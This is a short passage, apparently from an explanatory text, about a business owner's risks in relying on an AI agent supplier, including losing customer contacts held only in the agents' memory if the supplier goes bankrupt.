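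If the supplier fell behind its rivals, she would be glad to have the choice, provided she could switch to one of them. If the supplier went bankrupt, she would keep the tents, the crews and her reputation, but she would lose the customers' phone numbers unless somebody had kept a copy outside the agents' memory.
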